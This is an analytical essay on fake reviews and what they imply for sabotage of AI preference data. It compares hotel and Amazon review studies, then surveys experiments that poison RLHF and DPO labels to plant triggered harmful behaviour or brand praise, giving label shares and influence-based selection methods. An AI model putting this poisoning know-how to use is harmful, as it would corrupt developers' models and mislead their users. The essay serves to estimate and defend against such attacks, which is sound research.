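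Accounts that had posted only one review were a likely source of fakes, since the easiest way to post a fake is to create a new account. These accounts supplied 23% of TripAdvisor's reviews, and their reviews were more extreme than the rest. But hotels with neighbours did not receive a larger share of these reviews, and the other neighbour effects were weaker among these reviews. The fakers may have used accounts with a longer history, or TripAdvisor may already have removed many of the obvious fakes.

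Expedia could also have had false reviews, since a hotelier could book a room there to leave one. Iowa State University's *Iowa State Researchers Find High-end hotels manipulate reviews when competing with Airbnb* notes this about a later study that uses the same two sites. False reviews on Expedia would narrow the gap between the sites, so the estimates would be too low.

### What Yelp's filter suggests

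Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, uses an algorithm to filter out reviews it classes as suspicious. Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, used the filtered restaurant reviews as a stand-in for fakes. This measure is more direct than the hotel study's because it applies to individual reviews. Yelp had filtered about 16% of restaurant reviews, and these tended to be more extreme than the others, whether positive or negative.

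Restaurants were more likely to receive suspicious praise when their reputation was weak, because they had few reviews or because recent ones were bad. Chains, which benefit less from Yelp, were less likely to cheat. Restaurants were more likely to receive suspicious criticism when they faced more competition from independent restaurants serving similar food. This agrees with the hotel study, which covered a different trade and a different site.

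The 16% is the share of reviews that the filter set aside, not the share that were fake. Suppose 80 of 1,000 reviews are fake, and the filter catches 60 of them but also sets aside 100 honest ones. It has then filtered 16% of the reviews, although only 8% were fake and most of those it filtered were genuine. With a different error rate, the filter could set aside the same 16% even if many more reviews were fake.

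Such errors don't bias comparisons between restaurants if the filter makes them at the same rate for each one, but that is hard to guarantee. For instance, a new restaurant may attract customers who have never written a review before, and a filter that flags reviews from new accounts would make the restaurant look dishonest. Luca and Zervas offer evidence that filtered reviews are a reasonable proxy for fake ones. They also examined businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting. The sting supports their main results, but it is weaker support for their findings about sabotage, because a business that solicits reviews usually wants praise for itself.

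The evidence in both studies is that bad reviews are more common where a particular kind of competitor is nearby. Neither study identifies anyone who wrote a false one.

### When a common competitor arrives

Newer research suggests that sabotage can decline when competition increases. In *Competing with the Sharing Economy*, Nie describes work with Zheng and Sarkar on how hotels responded to Airbnb. They measured manipulation by the gap between TripAdvisor and Expedia reviews, and compared hotels with different numbers of Airbnb listings nearby.

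Where Airbnb was a stronger competitor, high-end hotels attacked one another less and promoted themselves more. Skift (2022) reports that these attacks fell by about 1.85% each quarter. Low-end hotels showed no meaningful change, and the researchers suspect that guests at these hotels pay less attention to reviews.

Nie thinks the hotels had acquired a common enemy, but self-interest would be enough to produce the same result. If a street has two hotels, guests who avoid one will mostly go to the other. Once there are also 50 flats to rent nearby, a hotel that drives guests away from its neighbour gains only some of them, while praise for itself still attracts guests from everywhere.

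The number of competitors is therefore a poor measure of the threat. An auditor at an AI company should ask where customers would go if the company's model got worse. A single rival that would gain most of them has a stronger motive to corrupt the model's feedback than each of five rivals would have if the customers scattered among them.

### What TripAdvisor catches

TripAdvisor has data that the economists lacked, including the technical traces that reviewers leave. TripAdvisor (2025) reported that it had stopped or removed 2.7 million fraudulent reviews in 2024, a year in which it received 31.1 million reviews. It sorts them into four categories, which TripAdvisor's *Review Transparency Report* (2023) defines:

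- **Boosting:** someone connected with a business, such as an owner, employee or relative, praises it.
- **Vandalism:** someone connected with a competing business posts a malicious review.
- **Paid reviews:** a business hires a person or firm to praise it.
- **Member fraud:** a user knowingly breaks the rules, perhaps to affect a ranking, but acts independently of any business on the site.

In 2024, boosting made up 54% of fake reviews on Tripadvisor, member fraud 39% and paid reviews 4.8%, according to NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*. That leaves 2.2% for vandalism, or about 59,000 reviews. Two of the percentages are given as whole numbers, so vandalism's share could be from about 1.2% to 3.2%. Becky Foley, Tripadvisor's head of trust and safety, called it a misconception that vandalism accounts for most fake reviews.

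On these figures, TripAdvisor caught about 25 cases of boosting for every case of vandalism. Vandalism's share was also low in earlier years. Travel Tomorrow reported that 93% of the fake reviews in 2020 were biased in a business's favour, 4% were paid and 3% were deliberately malicious. In 2018, biased praise made up 91% of fakes, according to Search Engine Land's *TripAdvisor says it blocked or removed nearly 1.5 million fake reviews*.

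### How both pictures could be true

The hotel study by Mayzlin and colleagues used reviews visible on TripAdvisor, so its estimate covers fakes that the site had missed or had not yet removed. TripAdvisor's own breakdown covers the fakes it caught. The two could differ widely if sabotage is harder to catch than self-promotion.

Fake criticism is probably harder to attribute than fake praise. The obvious suspect behind a cluster of fake praise is the hotel that received it, whereas fake criticism could come from any of several competitors, a former employee or an angry guest. Suppose TripAdvisor catches and correctly labels 60% of fake praise but only 10% of fake criticism. A ratio of 25 to one among the fakes it catches would then correspond to a true ratio of about four to one. Nobody outside the company knows the real detection rates, and hoteliers' reports may raise the rate for fake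 criticism, since hoteliers have good reason to report false attacks on their hotels but no reason to report false praise.

TripAdvisor's categories could also hide some sabotage. TripAdvisor counts a malicious review as vandalism only if it connects the writer with a competitor. Otherwise, the review could end up under member fraud, which covers users who seem to have acted alone. If a competitor pays a stranger to attack a hotel, the review doesn't fit the definition of paid reviews, which mentions only praise.

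Member fraud amounted to about a million reviews in 2024. If competitors were secretly behind one in twenty of them, sabotage would rise from 2.2% to about 4.2% of fake reviews. If competitors were behind all of them, it would reach 41%, not far below boosting's share. That is very unlikely, because many people attack businesses for reasons unrelated to competition. In 2022, for example, TripAdvisor blocked almost 40,000 reviews of 419 properties after political controversies and other publicised incidents, with the war in Ukraine a major cause.

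TripAdvisor's rules also affect how much boosting it counts. Fake reviews rose from 2.4% of submissions in 2018 to 4.4% in 2022 and more than 8% in 2024, but Foley attributes the latest rise to better detection and a stricter policy on incentives, such as rewards for employees whom guests mention by name. TripAdvisor linked 360,000 of the reviews it removed in 2024 to such employee schemes. Real guests may have written some of these reviews and meant what they said, in which case the reviews would not be false feedback in the sense used here. If all 360,000 were counted as boosting, excluding them would lower the ratio from 25 to about 18.

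The six and seven reviews in the hotel study make sabotage look more common than it is. They are differences between extreme cases, while TripAdvisor's figures are totals. Mayzlin and colleagues warn that they cannot estimate the baseline level of manipulation common to all hotels.

Their published averages do allow a rough calculation for a typical hotel. About 76% of the hotels had a neighbour, and a neighbour added 2.3 negative reviews, which gives

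0.76 × 2.3 ≈ 1.7 false negatives per hotel

On the other side, 17% of the hotels were independent, which added 2.4 points, and 69% had a small owner, which added 3.1 points:

(0.17 × 2.4% + 0.69 × 3.1%) × 120 ≈ 3.1 false positives per hotel

Sabotage is then a little over half as common as self-promotion, instead of nearly as common. Both figures are incomplete, since a rival a kilometre away may still attack an isolated hotel, and a chain hotel with a large owner may still praise itself. The self-promotion figure probably leaves out more, because every hotel can profit from praising itself, whereas sabotage requires a suitable victim.

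Fake bookings push the ratio in the same direction. In a letter to the European Commission, TripAdvisor (2025) opposed an Italian proposal to require proof of purchase, arguing in part that businesses can issue receipts to themselves. A hotel can issue receipts for fake stays at its own property, but not at a competitor's. Expedia's reviews therefore probably contain more false praise than false criticism, so a comparison with Expedia would understate self-promotion more than sabotage.

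### A starting estimate

The hotel study gives a ratio of roughly one act of sabotage to two of self-promotion, and TripAdvisor's count gives one to 25. The hotel study's ratio is probably too high because it misses much of the self-promotion, and TripAdvisor's is probably too low because it misses sabotage that nobody traced to a competitor. An auditor could reasonably start with one to seven, roughly the geometric mean of the two, but no study has measured that ratio, and the true one could easily be near either estimate.

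If the operator of a voting leaderboard discovers 140 votes that developers arranged for their own models, it should expect about 20 more that developers arranged against their competitors, though anything from six to 70 is plausible. If it finds no votes against competitors, it should suspect its detection methods before concluding that there was no sabotage.

The ratio is less useful for preference data, because an AI company has little reason to promote itself in a rival's training set. An auditor of that data needs to know what share of all feedback is sabotage. At a typical hotel, the 1.7 fake negative reviews are about 1.4% of the 120 total, and the share could be nearly 5% at a hotel next to an independent competitor with a small owner. The vandalism that TripAdvisor caught in 2024 was about 0.2% of all the reviews it received.

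A developer with 200,000 labels would have 400 false ones at a rate of 0.2% and 2,800 at 1.4%. The higher rate comes from a site where anyone could post under any name, so it is a better guide to thumbs ratings or public votes than to the work of annotators who have passed an interview and a background check. For those annotators, even 0.2% may be an overestimate.

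## What fake reviews cost and what they earn

Businesses use fake reviews to praise themselves more often than to attack their rivals, partly because praise costs less. If a $33 product on Amazon costs $20 to make, a fake five-star review of it costs the seller about $26. A fake one-star review of a competitor's identical product costs about $36 if the reviewer has to buy the product. The negative review moves the rating further than the positive one, but many of the customers it drives away go to sellers other than the attacker.

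### Buying praise on Facebook

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studies about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were recruiting fake reviewers in private Facebook groups. Research assistants found the products by searching those groups from October 2019 to June 2020, so the researchers did not have to guess which products had fake reviews. They then followed each product's ratings, sales rank, price and advertising.

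The trade was large and barely hidden. In 2020, the researchers found about 23 such groups on an average day, each with around 16,000 members and 568 new review requests. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but others soon replaced them.

A customer bought the product on Amazon and posted a five-star review, and the seller then refunded the price through PayPal. Most sellers also covered the sales tax and PayPal's fee. For about 15% of products, the seller added a commission, which averaged $6.24 and never exceeded $15. Because the reviewer had bought the product, Amazon marked the review as a verified purchase.

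These products already had high ratings, averaging 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw their sellers recruiting fake reviewers, compared with 4.2 for the products that appeared alongside them in search results. Earlier fake reviews may have raised the 4.4 average. The median product had 45 reviews and had been on sale for about five months. Only 94 of the 1,500 were in their first month on sale when their sellers sought fake reviews. Almost none belonged to a well-known brand.

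### A short rise in ratings and sales

Once recruitment began, the average rating in each week's new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to 4.5, but it began to fall back after about two weeks. The number of new reviews nearly doubled. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. The products also moved up Amazon's search results and kept most of that gain for at least two months after recruitment ended.

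The fake reviews may not have caused all of the extra sales. Those sales include purchases by the paid reviewers themselves, and with new reviews up by about five a week, those purchases could account for much of the increase. Many sellers also cut their prices and bought more advertising at the same time.

Amazon accidentally provided a better test in mid-March 2020, when it deleted far more reviews than usual, without its normal delay. Sellers who had just started recruiting reviewers had paid for reviews that soon disappeared. He et al. compared 78 of these sellers' products with 1,412 products whose sellers had recruited at other times. Matching the two groups on age, ratings and number of reviews left 48 products in the first group and 987 in the second.

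They measured sales by Amazon's sales rank, where a lower number means higher sales. The unlucky products' rank number rose by about 22%, which fits with sellers' tendency to start recruiting when sales were already falling. In the regression, which uses logarithms, the difference between the groups is −0.375. Since exp(−0.375) is about 0.69, fake reviews that stayed up lowered the rank number by about 31%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 45%.

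In an earlier draft, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) gave the reduction as 45.5%. That figure expresses the same gap as a percentage of the rank number with fake reviews, which would have been 45.5% higher without them.

Several checks support the result. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how their prices, coupons or advertising changed. Amazon's deletions were concentrated on particular reviewers rather than particular products. When the researchers pretended that the purge happened four weeks earlier or later, the difference disappeared. Still, 48 products is a small group, and the purge coincided with the first Covid lockdowns, which may have changed demand for some products more than others.

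Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of products that bought fakes, compared with 23% for similar products. But the median deleted review had been up for 53 days, and half of the recruitment campaigns lasted six days or less, so sellers had weeks to profit before the reviews came down. The researchers also saw no sign that Amazon ranked these products lower in its search results.

### When a fake review pays for itself

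The Amazon study is also a chapter of He (2023), *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation*, which sets out the seller's arithmetic. The seller refunds the price, the sales tax and the PayPal fee, but gets most of the price back, because Amazon passes on the money from the sale after taking its own fee. What the seller really loses is

cost of one fake review = cost of making the product + price × (tax + PayPal fee + Amazon's fee) + any commission to the reviewer

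The thesis puts tax at 6.56% and the PayPal fee at 2.9%. Amazon's fee is 8% or 15% in nearly all categories. With the 8% fee, the three add up to about 17.5% of the price.

The products in the study had an average price of $33. Suppose one costs $20 to make and the seller pays no commission. A fake review then costs the seller $25.76 ($20 + $5.76). Each additional honest sale earns $10.36 ($33 − $20 − $2.64), so the review has to bring in about 2.5 honest sales to pay for itself. A commission of $6.24 would raise that to about 3.1.

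If the product costs only $8 to make, the fake review costs $13.76 and an honest sale earns $22.36, so the seller breaks even with less than one extra sale. Low production costs make the free product cheaper to give away and each later sale more profitable. He's thesis compares two products that both sell for $25. To break even, a fake review must bring in 2.4 sales for the product that costs $15 to make and 8.1 for the one that costs $20.

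The researchers could not see how many fakes each seller bought, so they could not calculate the profit on an actual campaign. If ten fake reviews added four honest sales a week, the seller whose product costs $20 to make would need about six weeks to recover the money, and much of the boost might be gone by then. The seller whose product costs $8 would need less than two weeks. Neither calculation includes the risk of punishment or the fakes that Amazon blocks before anyone reads them.

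### Do better or worse firms fake more?

Economists disagreed in theory about which firms would buy fake reviews. Dellarocas (2006) showed that better firms might buy more of them, and that the fraud would then do little harm. His result requires each rise in rating to add more sales than the last. Suppose that going from 3.5 stars to 4 adds 10 sales a week, while going from 4 to 4.5 adds 30. A firm that deserves 4 stars then gains three times as much from an extra half-star as a firm that deserves 3.5, so it would spend more on fakes. Every rating would be exaggerated, but shoppers who picked the highest one would still get the best product. Sherry He and colleagues consider the condition plausible on Amazon, because ratings affect a product's place in the search results.

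Mayzlin (2006) concluded the opposite, that firms put more effort into posing as satisfied customers when their products are inferior. A good product already gets honest praise, so its maker has less need to pay for fake praise.

The two theories make different predictions about what happens when a seller stops buying fake reviews. If sellers of good products buy them, the products' ratings should hold up as real customers arrive. But on Amazon, within a few weeks after recruitment ended, the products' new ratings were lower than before it began, and the share of one-star reviews had risen by about 70%. Sales also fell.

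New products did worst, which counts against the argument that good new products need fake reviews to get noticed. Among products on sale for less than 60 days when recruitment started, more than 20% of ratings were one-star two months after it stopped. The one-star reviews also focused more on product quality than one-star reviews elsewhere did.

This evidence favours Mayzlin, and the break-even figures suggest one reason why: a seller who spends less on materials can buy praise more cheaply. But the evidence isn't conclusive. Some buyers may have given one star because the product fell short of its inflated rating, even if it was no worse than the alternatives. The sample also comes from Facebook groups that research assistants could find and join, and better-known brands may buy fakes more discreetly. Because these sellers were paying for praise, the evidence also doesn't show whether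 weak firms attack their competitors more.

### What shoppers lose

He and colleagues inferred harm to shoppers from complaints. Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, measured it in an experiment with 10,000 people in Britain. Each participant visited an imitation of Amazon and chose one of five equally priced products of the same type (dash-cams, headphones or cordless vacuum cleaners), with a chance of receiving it for free. The consumer organisation Which? had tested all five and named one a Best Buy and another a Don't Buy, but participants did not see these verdicts.

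Without fake reviews, about 10.5% of participants chose the Don't Buy product. Inflating its star rating raised that share by 5.8 percentage points, and adding fake written reviews raised it by about 6 more, to roughly 22%. Crude fakes worked about as well as careful ones, even when the reviewer admitted being paid.

To estimate what the bad choices cost, the researchers asked another 1,000 people what they would pay for each product if they knew its quality. By this measure, fake star ratings and review text together cost shoppers about 12 cents per dollar spent. People who distrusted reviews lost only 8 cents, but frequent online shoppers were more easily misled. A warning at the top of the page, with tips on spotting fakes, cut the loss by 44%.

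The experiment shows how much harm fake reviews do when the worst product has them. It could not test whether the worst product usually has fake reviews, because the researchers chose which product to promote.

The ratings in the experiment were also inflated far more than those on Amazon. Akesson and colleagues estimate that one extra star increases demand for the bad product by 38%. Their fake stars increased it by 55%, which implies they added nearly a star and a half to the rating. At the same rate, the fifth of a star that sellers gained on Amazon would increase demand by about 8%. If fake reviews raised sales there by much more than that, they probably also worked in other ways, such as by moving products up the search results.

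### How few reviews can reorder a city's hotels

Search position matters for hotels too, since travellers seldom read to the end of a list. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Online Visibility*, Lappas, Sabnis and Valkanas (2016) used 2.3 million TripAdvisor reviews of 4,709 hotels in 17 cities to simulate attacks on the rankings. They defined a hotel's visibility as the chance that a traveller would consider it, given the facilities the traveller wanted and the hotel's place in the list. For each hotel, they calculated the fewest fake reviews it would need to overtake each competitor above it.

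In Los Angeles, 50 fake reviews were enough for 80% of these overtakes if the attacker both praised itself and criticized the competitor. This result used an imitation of TripAdvisor's popularity ranking, which gives recent reviews more weight. When hotels were ranked by their plain average rating, the same result took about four times as many fake reviews.

The difference arises because fake reviews are always recent. If a hotel has 1,000 reviews that average four stars, lowering its average to three would take 500 one-star reviews. If the site counts only the latest 100 reviews, and these also average four stars, it would take 50. Favouring fresh information therefore makes manipulation cheaper. Lappas and colleagues suggest giving the newest reviews less weight for a while, to give the site time to remove fakes. With this change, even 1,000 fakes completed only 50% to 70% of the overtakes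 in their simulation.

Whether praise or criticism worked better depended on how far down the list travellers looked. If they considered only the first few hotels, praise completed about 70% of the overtakes. Criticism alone completed no more than 40%, even with 1,000 reviews, because lowering the rank of another hotel that nobody sees doesn't help much. If travellers considered a longer list, criticism completed up to 90% and praise about 60%.

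These comparisons probably make sabotage look more effective than it is, because each considers overtaking only one competitor. A hotel that praises itself passes every hotel on the way up, while one that relies on criticism has to attack them one by one. To climb from tenth place to fifth, it would need to bring down five hotels. Lappas and colleagues also simulated rankings, not bookings, so they could not tell whether overtaking a competitor would earn back what the reviews cost.

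### The price of attacking a rival

On a site that lets anyone post, false criticism need not cost more than false praise. If the site requires reviewers to buy the product, false criticism costs more because the saboteur's money goes to the competitor. A business that buys its own product to review it gets the money back, as Lappas and colleagues point out.

Suppose a seller of the $33 product hires someone to buy and criticise a rival's identical product. The seller must cover the price, tax and PayPal fee, which come to $36.12. That is $10.36 more than the $25.76 cost of a fake review of the seller's own product, because Amazon pays the rival for the sale and the rival earns its usual profit. The sale also improves the rival's sales rank, and the rival is worse off only if the review drives away more than one honest customer.

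At the average commission of $6.24, the attack would cost $42.36. A reviewer might want a higher commission to attack a stranger's business, or might not care.

He's thesis gives this extra cost as one reason to expect few fake negative reviews on Amazon. The other is that many sellers share the benefit. The attacker has to win about 3.5 of the rival's customers to recover $36.12. If only one in ten of the customers who leave the rival comes to the attacker, the rival has to lose about 35 customers for the attacker to break even.

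A one-star review changes a good rating more than a five-star review does. If a product has 45 reviews averaging 4.4 stars, one more five-star review raises a plain average by 0.013 stars, while a one-star review lowers it by 0.074, nearly six times as much. A fake one-star review costs 40% more than a fake five-star one, so each dollar spent on it moves the rating about four times as far. If shoppers respond equally to rises and falls in ratings, sabotaging a rival is a better investment than promoting one's own product when the attacker wins more than about a quarter of the customers the rival loses.

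| | Product costs $20 to make | Product costs $8 to make |
|---|---|---|
| Fake praise for one's own product | $25.76 | $13.76 |
| Fake criticism of a rival's identical product | $36.12 | $36.12 |
| Rival's profit on the purchase | $10.36 | $22.36 |
| Share of the rival's lost customers that makes sabotage the better investment | 25% | 46% |

If the site required no purchase and the two kinds of review cost the same, that share would be about 18% for either product. A purchase requirement therefore discourages sabotage most where profit margins are high. It does much less to prevent self-promotion, as the verified fakes on Amazon show. A saboteur on Amazon could skip the purchase, but the site gives unverified reviews less weight.

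These percentages are rough, because Amazon doesn't use a plain average and fake praise also helps a product by adding to its number of reviews. But a saboteur is more likely to reach those percentages in a market with two or three big competitors than among the many sellers of humidifiers. Lappas and colleagues note that Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission fined Samsung $340,000 in 2013 for hiring two companies to post negative reviews about HTC, one of its main competitors in phones.

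To post a verified review, a saboteur has to buy something from the business under attack. An AI developer, by contrast, pays its annotators, so a rival that corrupted one of them would pay only the bribe while the developer kept paying the annotator's wages.

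## How much false feedback it takes to damage a model

If a saboteur reversed 5% of a developer's preference labels at random, the developer would need about 23% more labels to learn as much as before. That would add expense but wouldn't ruin the model. Planting a specific fault can take far fewer false labels. In one experiment, falsifying half a percent of the labels was enough to make a model's answers noticeably more harmful whenever a secret phrase appeared in the question. Faults that ordinary users would run into generally took more false labels, and in one case 25%.

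### What random false labels cost

Suppose a fraction p of honest annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and a saboteur reverses a randomly chosen share e of the labels. The recorded votes for A are then the honest ones that survive, plus the votes for B that the saboteur reversed:

p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Subtracting one half from each side and rearranging gives

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

so A's lead over an even split shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. If 55% of people prefer A and the saboteur reverses 5% of the labels, A's recorded share falls to 54.5%. A still wins, but the developer needs more labels to be confident of it.

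The standard error measures how far a share in a sample of n labels is likely to stray from the true share. For closely matched answers it is about 1/(2√n). When the lead shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e, the standard error has to shrink by the same factor to give the same confidence. Because it falls only with the square root of n, the developer needs

1 / (1 − 2e)²

times as many labels. In the 55% example, A's lead reaches two standard errors, a common test for ruling out chance, after about 400 honest labels. It takes about 490 if the saboteur reverses 5% of them, and about 620 at 10%.

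| Share of labels reversed at random | Lead that remains | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99.6% | 0.8% more |
| 1.4% | 97.2% | 5.8% more |
| 5% | 90% | 23% more |
| 10% | 80% | 56% more |
| 25% | 50% | 4 times as many |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times as many |
| 50% | None | No number is enough |

The two lowest rates are the earlier estimates of sabotage from hotel reviews. At the lower one, 400 of a developer's 200,000 labels would be reversed, and the developer would need about 1,600 extra labels to make up for them. At the higher one, 2,800 would be reversed, and the developer would need about 11,700 extra. At low rates, the developer therefore needs about four extra labels for each reversed one. An annotator who clicks without reading does about half as much harm per label, because half of the random clicks match the honest judgement by chance.

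The formula applies when people are almost evenly split. If 90% of people prefer A, reversing 5% of the labels raises the number of labels needed by about 65%, but only from about two to about four.

### What experiments with noisy labels find

Random reversals also shrink the gaps between the reward model's scores, especially the largest ones. With 5% of labels reversed, a small gap of 0.2 between two answers falls to 0.18, while a gap of 5, which means 99% of people prefer the same answer, falls to 2.8. The better answer still scores higher until the saboteur reverses half the labels, so a reward model should keep picking the right answer long after its scores have begun to bunch together. The random label swaps in *Aligning to Illusions* had a similar effect.

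A harder test is whether a chatbot trained on such labels behaves worse. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) took about 42,500 comparisons in which annotators had picked the less harmful of two answers and reversed some of the labels. They then used DPO to train open models on the comparisons and measured how much more harmful the models became. Reversing 25% of the labels, chosen for their influence on training, did as much harm as reversing 50% at random.

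Simple arithmetic may explain why the chosen reversals were about twice as effective. Suppose 73 of 100 people prefer A. A saboteur who reverses only votes for A needs 23 reversals to produce a tie. One who reverses votes at random needs about 50, because some of the reversals turn votes for B into votes for A. The comparison is loose, because the experiment had one label for each pair of answers rather than a hundred.

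Even the more efficient saboteur had to control a quarter of the data, far more than any single annotator or user supplies in an ordinary feedback pipeline.

### The first experiments with planted faults

Researchers have paid more attention to faults that appear only when a user's message contains a certain word or phrase, called a trigger. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested whether a dishonest annotator could use a trigger to make a chatbot give harmful answers. They used two versions of Meta's open model Llama 2, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

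Just 212 false labels, or 0.5% of the total, were enough to break the reward model. With the trigger present, the smaller version scored the safer answer higher 42.5% of the time, down from 73.3%, so it favoured harmful answers more often than not. Without the trigger, its accuracy stayed at about 74% even when 10% of the labels were false, so a developer who tested it on ordinary questions would have seen nothing wrong.

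The chatbot itself was much harder to corrupt. The fault appeared reliably only when about 5% of the labels, roughly 2,100, were false. With 3% false labels, the researchers could produce a fault limited to one topic, or a weaker general fault if they trained the chatbot for twice as long.

RLHF seems to offer some protection because the fault has to carry over twice, first into the reward model and then into the chatbot. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF may also tolerate false labels because it has to cope with honest annotators who disagree. They thought falsifying 5% of the feedback might be impractical for a real attacker, and they had made the attack easier by assuming that the developer reused the attacker's questions in both stages and didn't check the labels.

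*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack closer to commercial rivalry. The attack was meant to make a language model praise or criticise six named targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and Shell, without a trigger in the prompt. The attacker could add entire comparisons, including newly written answers, to a public dataset. The researchers added 3,500 comparisons to a dataset of 349,000 (1%) and 2,000 to one of 44,000 (4.6%).

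The reward model had 3 billion parameters and the language model 11 billion. In each round of training, the language model wrote 32 answers to every question and was then trained on the one the reward model scored highest. A small bias in the reward model therefore grew from one round to the next.

Praise was easier to implant than criticism. After three rounds, the model praised the target in at least 95% of its answers in 10 of the 12 cases (six targets in each of two datasets). Criticism never reached that level, and in five of the 12 cases it appeared in 3% of answers or fewer. Three of those five failures were attacks on companies: Pfizer in one dataset, and Coca-Cola and Shell in the other. In the dataset where the attack on Pfizer failed, 11% of answers criticized Coca-Cola.

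This difference matters because a competitor would want the criticism. One possible explanation is that honest annotators dislike negative answers, so the attacker has to overcome their labels. The smaller dataset supports this. Before the attack, the reward model trained on it preferred an answer criticising a target to a good ordinary answer 14% of the time, and an answer praising a target 31% of the time. But dislike of criticism can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five failures happened in the larger dataset, built from Reddit votes, and the figures there were 67% for criticism and 62% for praise.

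The successful attacks would also have been easy to notice. A chatbot that brings up Coca-Cola in nearly every answer, even on unrelated subjects, would not pass a developer's tests. An attacker would need a weaker or narrower effect, which Baumgärtner and colleagues did not try to produce.

The researchers examined which stage of training mattered. Their false data influenced both the answers that the language model first learned to write and the reward model that later judged its answers. When they used an uncorrupted reward model to choose among the corrupted language model's answers, it seldom picked those that mentioned the target, unless most of the answers did. A saboteur whose data reaches only one stage therefore achieves much less, and a developer gains some protection by getting the data for the two stages from separate sources.

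### The same attack on 22 models

The results of a single experiment may depend more on the model than on the attack. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran the same attacks on 22 open models of 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. In one attack, they altered 3% of the comparisons so that a trigger would make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks or one of two political subjects.

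The attack's success depended heavily on the model. Across the four subjects, the trigger raised mentions by an average of less than one percentage point in one model and 82 points in another. Success also depended on the subject. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the trigger raised mentions of Starbucks by 95 points and mentions of Tesla by only 4. A saboteur who had tested an attack on one brand and one model could have predicted little about how it would work on others.

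Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the average rise was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the one with 14 billion parameters and 54 for the one with 32 billion. The two Yi models were almost unaffected, the larger one slightly less affected than the smaller. Rando and Tramèr had also found that larger size gave no protection, although they compared only two models.

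Fu and colleagues varied the share of false data from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the number of mentions rose roughly in a straight line. For Tesla in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, their fitted line is

log f = 143.37r − 7.41

where f is the fraction of answers that mention Tesla and r is the fraction of false data. Each additional percentage point of false data multiplies the mentions by about four. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of false data can change a model substantially, but this line suggests otherwise. It predicts a mention in one answer in about 1,650 with no false data, one in 800 at 0.5%, one in 22 at 3% and nearly four in five at 5%. For that brand and model, a saboteur with a small budget would get almost nothing.

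A second set of attacks used 5% false data to make the models worse in a general quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, when the trigger appeared. Helpfulness scores fell by between 21 and 58 points across all 22 models. Honesty was much harder to damage, and its score never fell by more than 12 points.

### Fewer false labels under DPO

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tested triggers, using the same comparisons as Rando and Tramèr but training with DPO. They needed to reverse about 4% to 5% of the labels when they chose them at random, much as in RLHF. By choosing influential labels, they got a similar effect after reversing 0.5%.

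How many fewer false labels a targeted attack needs depends on the measure. After the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had trained for five passes through the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of its answers from one to five. The model scored 3.42 when 0.5% of labels were chosen for their influence and falsified, and 3.43 when 4% were chosen at random, so the targeted attack had nearly the same effect with one-eighth as many false labels. On the other measure, which used a reward model trained on honest feedback, the 0.5% attack was somewhat less effective than the 4% one, scoring 2.46 against 3.02. After only two passes, the 0.5% attack had hardly any effect on GPT-4's rating.

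To find the influential labels, the attacker needed the whole dataset and a copy of the victim's model trained on it. Substituting another model would not have worked well, because the most influential 0.5% of labels for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma, the other two models in the study. Mistral and Gemma had only 22% of theirs in common. A competitor without access to the developer's data and model would be much closer to the 4% case than to the 0.5% case.

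Rando and Tramèr tested one way of choosing which labels to corrupt in RLHF, and found that an attacker who concentrated on the most harmful conversations did about as well against the reward model as one who picked at random. DPO therefore looks more vulnerable than RLHF to a well-informed attacker, but not necessarily to an ordinary annotator.

Adjusting the training method helps somewhat. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that models were easier to corrupt when trained with a lower β, which lets them move further from their starting point. Fu and colleagues compared DPO with four alternatives. The most resistant, IPO, reduced the average damage from 30 points to 23. A variant designed to cope with randomly wrong labels reduced it only to 29, presumably because the false labels in the attack all pushed in the same direction.

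In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest reversed labels that could achieve a given effect. They started with an existing attack that reverses 5% of labels to make a model's answers longer, with no trigger, and tried to get the same result with fewer reversals. On a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, the original attack reversed about 8,000 labels and made the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's answers 108% longer on average. Reversing about 5,600 labels, or 30% fewer, still made the answers 87% longer.

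Cutting the number of reversals did not always work so well. In Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft, a similar cut halved the effect. On a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, the researchers could drop only 8% to 13% of the reversals, and on their smallest dataset, with 3,820 comparisons, they could drop none.

A reward model represents an answer as a list of a few thousand numbers. If the developer has many more labels than that, different patterns of labels can produce the same reward model, and an attacker can use the pattern with the fewest reversals. The attacker can therefore reverse a smaller share of the labels in a larger dataset, but still needs more false labels in total, about 5,600 (3.5% of 160,800) compared with about 190 (5% of 3,820).

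| Experiment | Parameters | Fault | Trigger | Share of false data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | 7 and 13 billion | Harmful answers | Yes | 5%, or 3% for one topic | Fault appears in the chatbot |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 11 billion | Praise for a named target | No | 1% or 4.6% | In at least 95% of answers in 10 of 12 cases |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 11 billion | Criticism of a named target | No | 1% or 4.6% | In 3% of answers or fewer in 5 of 12 cases |
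| Fu and colleagues | 0.5 to 32 billion | Mentions of a brand or political subject | Yes | 3% | Average rise of 1 to 82 points, depending on the model |
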